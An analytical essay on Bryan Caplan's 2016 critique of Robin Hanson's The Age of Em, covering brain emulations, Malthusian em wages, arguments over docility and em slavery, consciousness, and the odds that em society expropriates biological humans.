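# Bryan Caplan's critique of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

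## Hanson's book and the course of the argument

Oxford University Press published *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life when Robots Rule the Earth*, by the economist Robin Hanson, on 1 June 2016. In it, Hanson forecasts how work, wages, cities and social life would change once engineers could copy human brains into computers. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, praised the book on the blog EconLog the day it came out and attacked it there six days later. Hanson answered on his own blog, Overcoming Bias, and the two argued through June and July before meeting in a public debate in New York in October. Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but disputed Hanson's conclusion that it would lead to a world of copied people with careers, friends and personalities much like ours, in an economy that doubles in size every month.

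### What an em is

An em, short for whole-brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain. Speaking about the book, Hanson described what it would take to make one. A scanner has to record the brain in fine enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type and connections. Neuroscientists also need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. A computer running these cell models, connected as in the scan, should behave as the original brain would in the same situation. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that with artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the em could hold a conversation or do a job. It would also remember being the person up to the moment of the scan, so someone would have to convince it that it was now the emulation.

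This recipe needs good models of cells but no theory of how cells together produce thought. Some readers doubted that anyone could have the first without the second. Tom West, commenting under Caplan's review, could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without first understanding every component vastly better, and anyone with that understanding could presumably edit an em as well as run it. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that one could remove while leaving the rest working.

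Hanson stated the book's premise in a post about diminishing returns to research. He wrote that the next revolution on the scale of farming or industry will come from human-level artificial intelligence, which will first take the form of ems. He guessed that this would happen within roughly a century, but the order of events was more central to his premise than the date. Even if ems took many centuries, he thought they would still arrive before anyone reached human-level AI by the usual route of writing algorithms, including statistical ones, because at past rates of progress that route should also take centuries.

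Because ems can be copied, once one em can do a job, a firm can run as many copies of it as it has computers for. As long as the job pays more than the hardware costs to run, someone gains by making another copy. The copies compete with each other, and the wage falls until it roughly equals the cost of the hardware. Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian" in a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. The term refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. For an em, subsistence means computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication. Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. An odd consequence is that talent stops earning a premium, because the ablest em can be as plentiful as any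 other. Lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors, so employers would hire more lawyers.

Biological humans could not live on such wages, so they would have to live on what they own. Hanson pictures most of them as comfortable retirees living far from the em cities.

The ems descend from a small number of exceptional people, and all the copies of one person form a clan, perhaps with billions of members. Wescott's profile of Hanson in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* describes an em that processes information 1,000 times faster than a human, in a robotic body about two millimetres tall, in a city made up of racks of computer hardware and the pipes that cool them. The em sees a virtual reality that includes tree-lined boulevards. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that perhaps 20% of ems do physical tasks. Since traffic congestion limits the size of cities today and virtual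 meetings cause little of it, Hanson expects most ems to crowd into a handful of huge, dense cities, or even a single one. Many ems are "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. The whole em era lasts a calendar year or two, which is one or two thousand years of subjective time for an em running at a thousand times human speed.

### Hanson's method

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson described his task as taking one technological scenario as given and working out its social consequences by applying simple, standard theories from many academic disciplines. He does not ask readers to believe that any of this will happen. He argued that there are no data on the future, so forecasters can only use theory drawn from past data. The book makes hundreds of specific forecasts, from the size of cities to the length of a career. Hanson first looks for what is likely if nobody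 makes a special effort to prevent it, and leaves hopes and warnings for afterwards.

Hanson wanted critics to grant the book's premises and then judge each forecast by how well it agrees with what simple, widely accepted theory implies. They were to judge this separately from whether they believed the forecast, all things considered, and from the scenario's probability and moral value. This consensus standard is a reasonable way to grade a thought experiment, but a generous one, because a forecaster could score perfectly and still describe a world that never comes about. It also presupposes that accepted theory implies an answer at each point where the scenario could branch, and Caplan pressed hardest on this assumption.

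### The exchange, June to October 2016

Caplan, the author of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, calls Hanson his best friend. He had read an early draft of *The Age of Em* and had already complained that it paid too little attention to humans. Hanson joined George Mason University's economics faculty in 1999, according to the university's page *Robin D Hanson*. Before that, he earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to MIT IDE.

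Caplan's first post on EconLog, dated 1 June, was mostly praise. He thought Hanson had written something close to a new genre, "hard social science fiction", which follows the known laws of social science as hard science fiction follows those of physics. He also warned that some of the book's claims ranged "from speculative to insane". On 7 June he published *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, with ten numbered objections.

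Hanson replied gratefully within the week. He noted that people who found the book not weird enough had been willing to review it, while those who found it too weird had mostly kept silent. He had heard of many who dropped plans to cover it once they realised what it was about. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he attributed six of the ten objections mainly to language and emphasis, and said two others concerned how much human nature varies. He took most seriously the remaining two objections, that owners would drive ems with pain and fear and that the economy could not possibly double every month.

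Some of the disputes over language were minor. Caplan objected that Hanson linked poverty with conservatism when income and conservatism barely correlate. Hanson said that he had explained the sense he meant, and Caplan replied that most readers would assume the usual one. The complaint about tone was more substantial. Hanson had asked readers who found subsistence wages frightening to remember that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived on them. Caplan asked whether a middle-class parent would feel better on hearing this about a child. Hanson answered that "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry", and that it was not his job to make readers like the em era. In his rejoinder of 13 June, Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He said that Hanson kept painting the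 em era in a favourable light, then protested under criticism that he was only describing it. Caplan seems right about the tone, since the book does dwell on the high-quality entertainment and comfortable retirement that poor ems could enjoy, but few of the forecasts depend on the tone.

On 10 June, between the review and the rejoinder, Caplan had summarized his view in ten short points in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, partly to avoid confusing readers, as he had accused Hanson of doing. The two men then put questions to each other. On 13 June Caplan asked Hanson to rate three worlds on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the earth as it is, the em era, and an em era that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson answered the same day, protesting that he had written as an expert on facts, not values. On 14 June Caplan said the answers dismayed him.

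Hanson asked in return how he would rank, for accuracy and for number of forecasts, among a large random sample of tenured social scientists given the same assignment of forecasting the em world from standard theory. On 16 June Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for number. Caplan based the low accuracy ranking on a single argument, that everything depends on which people get emulated and no simple standard theory covers that. If owners would choose the most docile people and treat them as slaves, he argued, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong.

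This objection is better than it may look, because it accepts Hanson's own standard and finds a gap in it. Hanson could not see how most of the details depended on ems' personalities, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan published the audit on 24 June and lowered his estimate of the error to 80%. Hanson replied the same day and got 63% from the same remarks.

At Caplan's suggestion, Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery, but he reported that he still could not find a rationale for Caplan's view. Caplan set out his reasons in *Slavery in the Age of Em* on 19 July. A day later, Hanson summarized the dispute so far in *Caplan Debate Status* and said he was surprised that a libertarian economist took such a dark view of competition. He also tried to state Caplan's position in terms Caplan would accept, an exercise known as an Ideological Turing Test. On 28 July,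 Caplan assessed the attempt line by line and concluded that Hanson understood him better than before but could still improve.

The debate took place on 17 October at the Soho Forum, a debating series in New York. The resolution was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" (Soho Forum, 2016), which closely follows a sentence in Hanson's book. Hanson argued for it and Caplan against, with Gene Epstein, the economics editor of *Barron's*, as moderator. Hanson and Caplan spent part of the debate on the meaning of "dominate". According to the account Caplan posted two days later, Hanson took it to mean something like being the most important part of a thing, and so had to say that tractors already dominate agriculture and that Mark Zuckerberg does not dominate Facebook. Caplan wanted the word to include control.

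The organisers polled the audience before and after the debate. According to Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, exactly as many people moved from yes to no as from no to yes. Even a lopsided vote would have been weak evidence about the book, because the resolution does not mention ems, "eventually" sets no deadline, and a listener could have accepted everything Hanson forecast and still voted no on Caplan's reading of "dominate".

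### How likely are ems?

Within a week, Caplan gave two very different estimates of how likely the em era is. He closed his review of 7 June by hoping that the era would come but calling it "astronomically unlikely". In his rejoinder of 13 June, he could believe in a 1% chance that ems would emerge within a century. He had defined the era as the time when emulation becomes practically feasible, so the two estimates concern much the same event, and 1% is much higher than "astronomically unlikely" implies. The second estimate is probably the more considered, because he offered it to distinguish the claim that ems will exist, which he found merely doubtful, from the claim that they will make the economy double every month, which he found crazy.

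Hanson was less confident in 2016 than the dispute might suggest. In a later post, he quotes the book's estimates that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% unconditionally. These figures estimate the book's usefulness, so they are not directly comparable with Caplan's 1%. In the same post, he raised the unconditional figure to 80% and offered to bet on it. He reasoned that if no single team ever invents general AI, plenty of tasks should remain for ems whenever they arrive, and that the scenario would stay relevant even if working ems earned only 10% of world income soon after their arrival. This relaxes the original premise considerably, since ems no longer have to come first.

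The technology for whole brain emulation is far from ready. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an undated FAQ, says that scanners with enough resolution for a human brain, the neuroscience to interpret the scans, and perhaps the computing power to run the result were still missing when it was written. It also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg's median estimate of 2064 for the first emulation technology. Ordinary AI, which Hanson expected to take centuries, has advanced much faster than that, and this is now a stronger reason to doubt his prediction that emulations will come first than any difficulty with scanning.

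At the Soho Forum, Caplan said he thought very few people would accept biological death so that a computer simulation of them could exist afterwards. The first scans would kill the person, because technicians would have to slice up the brain to read it. Hanson agreed that people today cannot conceive of doing this, but he expected the prospect to become attractive once many others had done it and the ems talked and acted like the people they came from and never died.

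That explains later volunteers better than the first ones, who have no crowd to follow. Hanson's scenario can still work with few volunteers, however, because copying is cheap and a few hundred suitable people would be enough to fill an economy. The difficulty is finding suitable people. If employers want the most productive workers alive, they need people who have unusually good lives to give up. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested that age changes the bargain, because at some point a vigorous successor who understands your ideas and can carry on your projects is worth more than another day of pain and diminished capacity. Hanson has arranged to have his head cryonically preserved once doctors declare him dead, which at least shows that some people want such bargains. But a scan late in life copies an old mind, and people who would exchange their bodies for a working copy may not be the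 people an employer would pick.

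## Which people would be copied, and whether they would be slaves

### Selecting for docility

Much of *The Age of Em* relies on analogy, with Hanson expecting ems to do what people usually do in similar situations. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objected that the analogy fails if the few people copied are very unusual. He asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he described ems that form no clans, own nothing and never make excuses.

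Caplan also inferred that ems would differ little from other AI. Hanson treats the two scenarios as very different because ems would have human nature. If owners select against most of human nature, the difference becomes modest, and Caplan called it silly to talk about ems' love lives and religiosity. He later compared ems to farm animals bred for docility, and commenters on his account of the Soho Forum debate discussed a similar comparison. The comparison is loose because farmers changed their animals over many generations, whereas an employer deciding whom to scan can choose only among people who already exist.

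Hanson thought the selection argument fit poorly with Caplan's second objection, that the book exaggerates how much people have changed. Caplan finds Shakespeare's characters and Rome's historians at least as easy to understand as modern ones, and concludes that human nature is largely constant. But average human nature can stay the same for two thousand years while individuals differ a great deal, and the selection argument requires only that some individuals be very docile.

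Hanson's better reply was that analogies can hold despite a lot of variation. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and workers in rich countries today accept far more explicit ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians still use what they know about people today to understand people in the past.

Hanson also doubted that employers would want docile workers most. He argued that competition should favour whoever produces most, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He asked Caplan to name workers who were. In July 2017 he added on Overcoming Bias that a few actors, musicians, athletes and writers already supply the whole world. Their employers can choose from everyone alive, much as em employers could, and the people they choose are not especially docile.

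Hanson had already answered a bleaker version of this worry from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander expected employers to alter ems as well as select them, using stimulants and removing sexual desire, until they were "effectively inhuman". In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated what human habits accomplish. He argued that breaks make workers more productive however motivated they are, and that workers whose minds wander sometimes notice problems or opportunities nobody had assigned them. Workers who focus only on their assigned task often lose out to colleagues who build social ties and practise office politics, and love and sex can help build those ties.

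These points are not equally good. Hanson estimates, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute of work and that rest restores 1% per minute, so workers need about a tenth of the day off. But Alexander also describes how an owner could avoid this by letting one em sleep, copying it when it is fresh, and deleting each copy when it tires and starting another. Hanson expects many copies to last only about an hour. Office politics is a doubtful example too, since a worker who is good at it gains partly by making colleagues worse off, and an owner choosing a whole team has little reason to want that. Mind-wandering is harder to dismiss, because the owner benefits when a worker notices something useful.

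How docile ems would be depends on how strongly docility correlates with value to the owner. Suppose both traits are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and an owner copies the most valuable person in a billion, who is about six standard deviations above average in value. That person's expected docility is 6ρ standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.2, that is 1.2 standard deviations, more docile than about 88% of people but hardly robot-like. If ρ is 0.8, it is 4.8, a level that roughly one person in a million reaches. Caplan's conclusion therefore requires a high correlation as well as a huge population to choose from.

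Hanson looked into docility for *The Future of Slavery*, his review of the economics of slavery. Personality researchers class docility with passivity, which is associated mainly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. Passivity is also associated with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs. Hanson's premise gives another reason to expect less demand for docile ems, because ems are worth running only where ordinary software cannot do the work, and software would presumably first take over the jobs that suit an obedient, unreflective worker.

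However, people who own workers may value obedience more than people who hire them. Hanson found no data on docility in slave prices, but he found that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away. According to Econlib's entry on American slavery, an unreliable slave could sell for up to 65% less. Buyers also valued ability, paying 55% more for a skilled blacksmith than for a prime field hand. Film studios and orchestras have to put up with difficult stars because the stars can leave, but an owner would not have to. Caplan's claim about personality therefore depends a good deal on his claim that ems would be slaves.

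### Threats and information

In the book, Hanson argues that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced industrial jobs because employers hardly ever use it. Caplan answers that an employer who used pain on free workers would lose them, which is convincing as far as it goes. Modern offices offer little evidence about how workers would respond to pain if they could not quit.

In an Econlib post of 19 July, Caplan corrected Hanson's summary of his view and explained his reasoning. His claim was that a large majority of ems, not all of them, would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued that most people would not see ems as human, because empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another, and that the law would follow public feeling. The humans who made the first ems would decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in.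 With no moral or legal barrier, they would do whatever was most profitable. He also argued that treating ems well would cost more and more as the em economy expanded, and that docile ems would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Caplan thinks the profitability of slavery depends on what owners know. Replying to Hanson in June, he conceded that slave owners had often used rewards alongside threats, which he attributed to imperfect information. An owner can see what a slave produces but not what the slave could produce. A low quota lets able slaves coast, while a high one punishes others for failing at something they cannot do. Caplan noted that an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of his slaves.

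Copying removes much of this guesswork. The owner makes a few dozen copies of an em, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel and records what they achieve. Every other copy has the same abilities, so the owner can demand that much from all of them under threat of horrible pain, and should seldom have to carry out the threat.

This is the most original part of Caplan's case, but it works best for uniform jobs. A trial shows what an em can do at the task tested. Research on an unsolved problem offers no such benchmark, because nobody knows beforehand how long it should take, and one copy may beat an identical one by luck. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the post, added that a human owner who checked once a day would see an ordinary em only once in every three or four years of the em's life, which he compared with sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. Owners would have to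 leave supervision to em managers, and McCluskey expected those managers to feel for their workers as human managers do. Caplan could reply that owners would choose unsympathetic managers, but the owners would then have to monitor those managers.

Caplan's main evidence that terror works for complex tasks is the Soviet nuclear programme. Stalin's leading scientists feared execution, could not flee and built a bomb quickly. He called this "just one example, but a powerful one", and cited no source for it. Even if the scientists were as frightened as he says, patriotism, privileges and the designs that Soviet spies obtained from the American project may also explain their speed. Hanson pointed out that slaves in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were not known for high productivity. Caplan agreed, but said that the camps existed to crush hated enemies rather than to maximise output. That may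 be true, but it leaves him with very few examples of terror used to get skilled work.

One of Hanson's readers questioned whether owning ems would be profitable, an issue neither economist dwelt on. In a model the reader credits to Domar, owning workers is pointless when free workers earn barely more than subsistence, because there is almost nothing to take from them. Hanson expects em wages to fall to about that level. If ems earned 0.1% more than their upkeep, monitoring that cost 0.1% of their upkeep would use up the whole gain. Slavery would then be profitable only if coerced ems produced noticeably more than free ones. The reader did suggest that owners could economise by training one em under harsh punishment and then copying it, which would spread the cost of the punishment over all the copies.

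### What past slavery suggests

Hanson's review starts from the idea that control over a person's pain, actions and income are separate rights, which an owner can combine in different ways. He describes four packages:

- **Full control:** the owner directs the slave closely and uses pain to force disliked work, as on a galley or in a cotton field.
- **Mixed control:** the slave decides many details of the work, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status.
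- **Debt:** the slave owes payments or a share of earnings but mostly chooses where to live and work.
- **Ransom:** the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates.

Owners tended to use mixed control for domestic slaves, for slaves who could easily escape or commit sabotage, and for complex jobs. Owners cannot get initiative, attention or creativity just by ordering it, and a resentful worker with discretion can do a lot of damage. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would be inefficient for most of them, and that debt would serve the owner nearly as well while hurting motivation less. He concedes that monitoring ems and preventing their escape would be easier, and that full control would probably be more efficient for some jobs.

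Some of the history in Robin Hanson's review is wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected its claim that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South. The share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina, and was a third across the slave states in 1861, according to Econlib's entry. Robin Hanson also wrote that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies, but in some interviews as many as 10% of former slaves reported a white father. Bradley Hansen knew of no historian who equates indentured servitude with slavery, as Robin Hanson's review seemed to do.

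These errors weaken Hanson's suggestion that slavery stays marginal even where it is legal, but they do not affect his argument about complex work. A correction about credit matters more for ems. Hanson had wondered whether poor credit markets kept Southern slaves from turning their bondage into debt, and Bradley Hansen replied that those markets were well developed. The Econlib entry offers another explanation: Southern legislatures restricted owners' right to free their slaves, and by the Civil War seven states had banned it unless the legislature specifically approved. Slaves commonly bought their freedom in the ancient world and Latin America. This supports Hanson's view that owners and slaves often gain from a milder arrangement, but the Southern restrictions show that a slave-owning class may use the law to prevent one.

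The same entry has evidence for both men's views on incentives. Slaveholders found rewards cheaper than force for jobs that required skill, initiative or self-discipline, and some enslaved artisans chose their own employers. But nearly three-quarters of slaves worked on plantations, where punishment was generally cheaper. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that plantation gangs did in roughly 35 minutes what a free farmer did in an hour. Stefano Fenoaltea argued that such an advantage could come only from coercion, because free employers can offer rewards too. So Hanson is right about skilled work under historical slavery, and Caplan is right that force can raise output when the owner can easily see the work.

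Hanson later read a collection of advice that Southern slave owners wrote for one another, and in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* he revised his view of why they inflicted pain. Most threats seemed to enforce rules about travel, marriage, washing, clothes and church, and owners asked for similar hours and effort from slaves of similar age, sex and health. He suspected that owners were displaying dominance more than seeking profit, in which case stronger competition should reduce such control. Owners had reason to present themselves as moderate, which weakens this evidence. Caplan could also say that owners asked for similar effort from similar slaves because they could not tell who was capable of more.

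Hanson's other defence is that he expects the first ems to come from high earners at the peak of their careers, who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery. He argued that because the first scans are destructive, these people either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. This makes it hard to believe that the first volunteers would knowingly accept slavery, but nobody would later be obliged to meet their expectations, especially if courts do not recognise ems as people. Hanson admits in his review that if the law allowed slavery, one productive enslaved em could supply copies for an entire slave sector. After that, only the relative efficiency of slavery and freedom would matter. He ended his July summary of the debate by promising to discuss productivity next.

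### The role of sympathy

A lunch with Caplan changed how Hanson understood their disagreement. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson wrote that Caplan sees sympathy, even between strangers, as a huge influence on how societies work, and listed nine things Caplan would expect without it. Caplan graded the list in *Robin's Turing Test*. He accepted the general statement and agreed that modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would earn as free workers. He rejected the claim that without sympathy the United States would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow, because there are prudential reasons not to, but he held that Americans would not do it even if it were profitable. He also denied that most of the world would now be slaves, because that would have required numerous major wars ending in abject defeat.

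The grading also shows that Hanson and Caplan disagree about why owners treated some slaves better than others. Hanson thinks owners treated artisans and city slaves better because harshness spoils complex work. Caplan thinks it was because owners could not tell how much those slaves could do, a problem he thinks copying would largely solve. He attributes the better treatment of domestic slaves mostly to sympathy, which he does not expect ems to receive. Hanson had supposed that Caplan expected people to treat ems about as harshly as they treat most mammals. Caplan replied that people would treat ems worse, more like characters in a video game.

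Hanson still could not see why slave ems would have to be so docile. Caplan said that docile slaves are more profitable because owners need not spend resources on frightening them, and noted that owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". In a note dated 28 July, Hanson answered that docility would be such a priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Either the rebellions or the extreme docility, he argued, would then put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers, at least in jobs that call for creativity or initiative. This is a good reply, and it exposes a tension in Caplan's case. Owners have less reason to give up talent for obedience if exact threats make coercion cheap, and free ems have a better chance of competing if it stays expensive.

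Some evidence suggests that people would be kinder to ems than Caplan expects. The Sentience Institute surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and found that about 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, though only 48% would include them in the moral circle. However, the question was about sentient AIs, and Caplan thinks ems would not be sentient. He also doubts that surveys are a good guide to behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat.

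Caplan preferred to bet on the law. On Econlib in 2017, he offered to bet that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Hanson would pay him at once, and Caplan would pay Hanson if either prediction failed while both men were alive, at odds adjusted for the short period. Because the terms cover every kind of AI, Caplan could win even if nobody builds an em in their lifetimes, in which case nobody would learn how people would treat one.

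## Whether ems are conscious, and what happens to biological humans

### The 2009 quarrel over uploading

Caplan expects people to feel little sympathy for ems, and he also doubts that ems would have feelings. He and Hanson had argued about this in November 2009 while discussing cryonics, the practice of freezing a person's head or body at death in the hope that later technology can revive it. In *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, Caplan recalled a lunch at which Hanson multiplied a series of factors to estimate how many years of life a person would gain from a contract to freeze their head. Caplan was fairly willing to defer to Hanson on the science, but he was disturbed by how little Hanson would count as survival. Hanson did not need his body back, or even a working brain, as long as his neurons lasted well enough for him to "upload himself" into a computer, which amounts to becoming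 an em.

Caplan told Hanson that an upload would be only a simulation. He asked whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him while he was alive and then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson answered that he would have got smaller, and that it all depended on what a person chose to define as himself. Caplan thought this made survival far too easy, because a person could then live for ages by identifying with his Y-chromosome, his writings or carbon. He also called Hanson typical of cryonics advocates. Ben Best, the president of the Cryonics Institute, corrected him in the comments on Econlib, saying that only a small minority wanted uploading and that most hoped to get their own bodies and brains back in youthful condition.

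Hanson replied the same day in *Philosophy Kills*, arguing that a person is the sum of his parts and their relations, and that the signals brain cells send one another are what matter. Bodies constantly replace their atoms, and nobody notices, because minds detect only changes that alter the signals. If all the signals in a brain stopped and later restarted, the person would still feel like the same person. Hanson saw no reason to care more if the same information moved to new parts that exchanged the same signals. If it moved into two sets of parts, each would feel like the original as much as anyone feels like the person they were yesterday.

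Caplan answered on Econlib that no physics textbook contains even an attempt to derive the fact that he feels pain or loves his children from neurons firing. Nobody can see pain through a microscope, so we can only infer that others feel it. If we can learn anything about this from neurology, he thought, it is that feelings require a biological brain. He argued that dissecting a brain doesn't show that a program simulating it would be conscious, just as it doesn't show that pouring the program over a fire would put it out.

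Caplan proposed a bet in which Hanson would choose hard science for him to read, and Caplan would report honestly whether it lowered his confidence in dualism, the view that minds are something more than matter. The loser would pay for the other's time. Hanson turned down the terms. One of his reasons, quoted in McKenzie (2009), was that people are more impressionable about such things when young, and Caplan was no longer young.

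The two men were arguing about both identity and consciousness, but the shotgun example bears only on identity. An upload could be a different person from Hanson and still feel pain, as an identical twin would. Hanson's point about replaceable parts is also more convincing about identity than about consciousness. When he says that people have only ever felt the signals between their cells, he assumes that the right signals are enough for feeling, which Caplan denies. Caplan's fire comparison has a similar weakness. A simulated calculator really does add, even though simulated water wets nothing, and he gave no reason to think that pain is more like wetness than like addition.

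Some of Caplan's readers asked him to imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond identically, and to say when the feelings would stop. Another reader pointed out that small changes can add up, since replacing neurons with bits of plastic would eventually kill a person even if no single swap made a noticeable difference. But the plastic would also stop the person from talking, whereas someone with artificial neurons would go on complaining of headaches exactly as before. Caplan has to accept that at some point these complaints would become false even though the person's behaviour hadn't changed. This is possible, and no conversation with an em could rule it out, because an accurate em would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

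### How many pages humans deserve

Caplan raised the dispute again in 2016 as the first of his ten objections. Hanson opens *The Age of Em* by noting that other writers on ems ask whether an em is conscious and whether it is "me", and he proposes to ask instead what kind of society ems would live in. Caplan thought this was an excellent plan but that Hanson did not follow it. He argued that a truly agnostic author would have given about half the book to biological humans, and estimated that Hanson gave them about 2%. He also objected to Hanson's remark that readers who see no point in picturing their descendants' lives should stop reading, because to Caplan, and he believed to almost everyone else, "descendants" means biological humans.

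Hanson replied that these complaints were about language and emphasis. He said he was applying the human sciences to ems throughout, and that replacing "people" with a phrase like "machines that act like people" would have made the book unreadable. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them and ems equal space would have meant a very short book.

Caplan found this bizarre. In his rejoinder to Hanson, he pointed out that on Hanson's own account humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status games, partisanship and religion.

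In the abstract of the book's chapter on humans, Hanson explains why he says so little about them. Humans live through only days while a typical em lives through years, so human psychology and behaviour have time to change only modestly. Most of these changes will come from outside, through wars, new products, and shifts in wages, interest rates and land rents. He adds that forecasters can say more about the middle of a distribution than about its edges, and humans are at the edge of em society.

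This answers part of Caplan's list, since birth rates can hardly change much within a year or two and religions seldom change that fast. But an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and Hanson expects humans to own much of it. Even a small fraction of that growth would transform their lives, so the claim that "very little happens" is hard to accept on Hanson's premises.

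Caplan's 50% test is less convincing. An author can be neutral about whether ems are conscious and still write mostly about them, because they do nearly all the work and cause nearly all the change. Hanson's descriptions of ems' inner lives are better evidence for Caplan. Hanson states that ems "think and feel like humans" and that being an em seems good to most of them, while a neutral author would have said only that ems would report this. This lapse in neutrality does not undermine the forecasts of wages or cities, since ems that felt nothing but behaved the same way would compete for the same jobs. It does affect whether readers should care more about the em era than about what happens to themselves.

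### Rich but marginal

Hanson writes that the industrial world has marginalised foragers and subsistence farmers, and that ems will do the same to humans. Caplan objected to this wording. He asked readers to suppose that foragers and farmers owned 90% of the world's financial assets and housing, and argued that nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. He also thought robots would "dominate" humans only in the sense that ordinary workers dominate shareholders, and asked whether anyone should pity General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars themselves.

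Hanson said that he had borrowed the vocabulary of people at his talks, who disliked humans leaving the centre of the action even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while. He also doubted that ownership brings as much control as Caplan supposed. In a comment on Econlib in June 2016, he asked a reader to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today. His point is fair for owners in general, and it is stronger for humans whose em managers would think a thousand times faster than they do.

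Both men describe humans as a group and so overlook the people with nothing to invest. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that humans would "collectively" be rich, and he advised making sure in advance that everyone has assets or insurance. He was blunter in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), writing that if robots of any kind did all the jobs, humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

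The dispute over "conservatism" is easier to settle. Hanson defines the term just before he uses it, as the end of a scale where poor nations fall because they value conformity, tradition and hard work more than rich nations do. He also warns that wealth is not the main reason individuals hold liberal views. But he labels the scale left and right, which makes the misreading Caplan complained of more likely.

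Caplan joked on publication day that Hanson suffered from "sweet grapes", trying to persuade readers that they would like a frightening future once they had it. Hanson told Klein that he was not advocating the em world and did not know what would follow the em era. The comfortable retirement he describes for humans is therefore a forecast for only a year or two.

### The odds of expropriation

In his tenth objection, Caplan argued that humans might not get even the two years. Hanson had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the em world. He reasoned that people today refrain from killing retirees and taking their property partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. Ems do not expect to become human, but they expect to retire, and retired ems would be vulnerable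 in similar ways.

Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

If the risk is the same in every generation and each generation's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of at least one expropriation in *n* generations is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 40% after about 102 generations. Caplan did not give the length of a generation. At 25 years each, 102 generations take about 2,550 subjective years, which fits his "millennia" but not Hanson's typical em, who lives 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year. That em's world would have 40 generations a year, and the risk would be about 18%. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a generation:

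| Subjective length of a generation | Generations per calendar year | Risk in one year | Risk in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Hanson expects em careers to last about a subjective century, which is a reason to use the longest generation length. Ems also reproduce by copying adults, so a firm could slow the drift Caplan fears by repeatedly restarting workers from an old scan that still remembers being human. Caplan expects ems to develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, so he thinks the risk per generation would rise. At the Soho Forum, according to Skenazy, he imagined the first five generations keeping humanity around out of "residual gratitude". If each generation lasted 25 subjective years, those five would pass in about six weeks of human time.

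The risk per generation could also fall with time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that em society would never expropriate humans and a 10% chance that it has a 5% risk of doing so in each generation. The first generation then poses the same 0.5% risk as in Caplan's example, but the total risk after 40 generations is under 9% and can never exceed 10%. Repeated risks add up as quickly as Caplan says only if the risk stays the same no matter how many generations have passed safely.

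Subjective time is probably the right measure for em politics, since ems could plot or rewrite a law within minutes of human time. It applies less well to anything that requires moving heavy objects across the planet, so ems could take humans' shares much faster than they could hunt down the owners. Caplan's 40% estimate was for expropriation, but in his rejoinder he shifted to killing, saying that humans were "likely to be wiped out" a year into the em era. Expropriation could still kill people who cannot earn wages, if nobody offered them charity.

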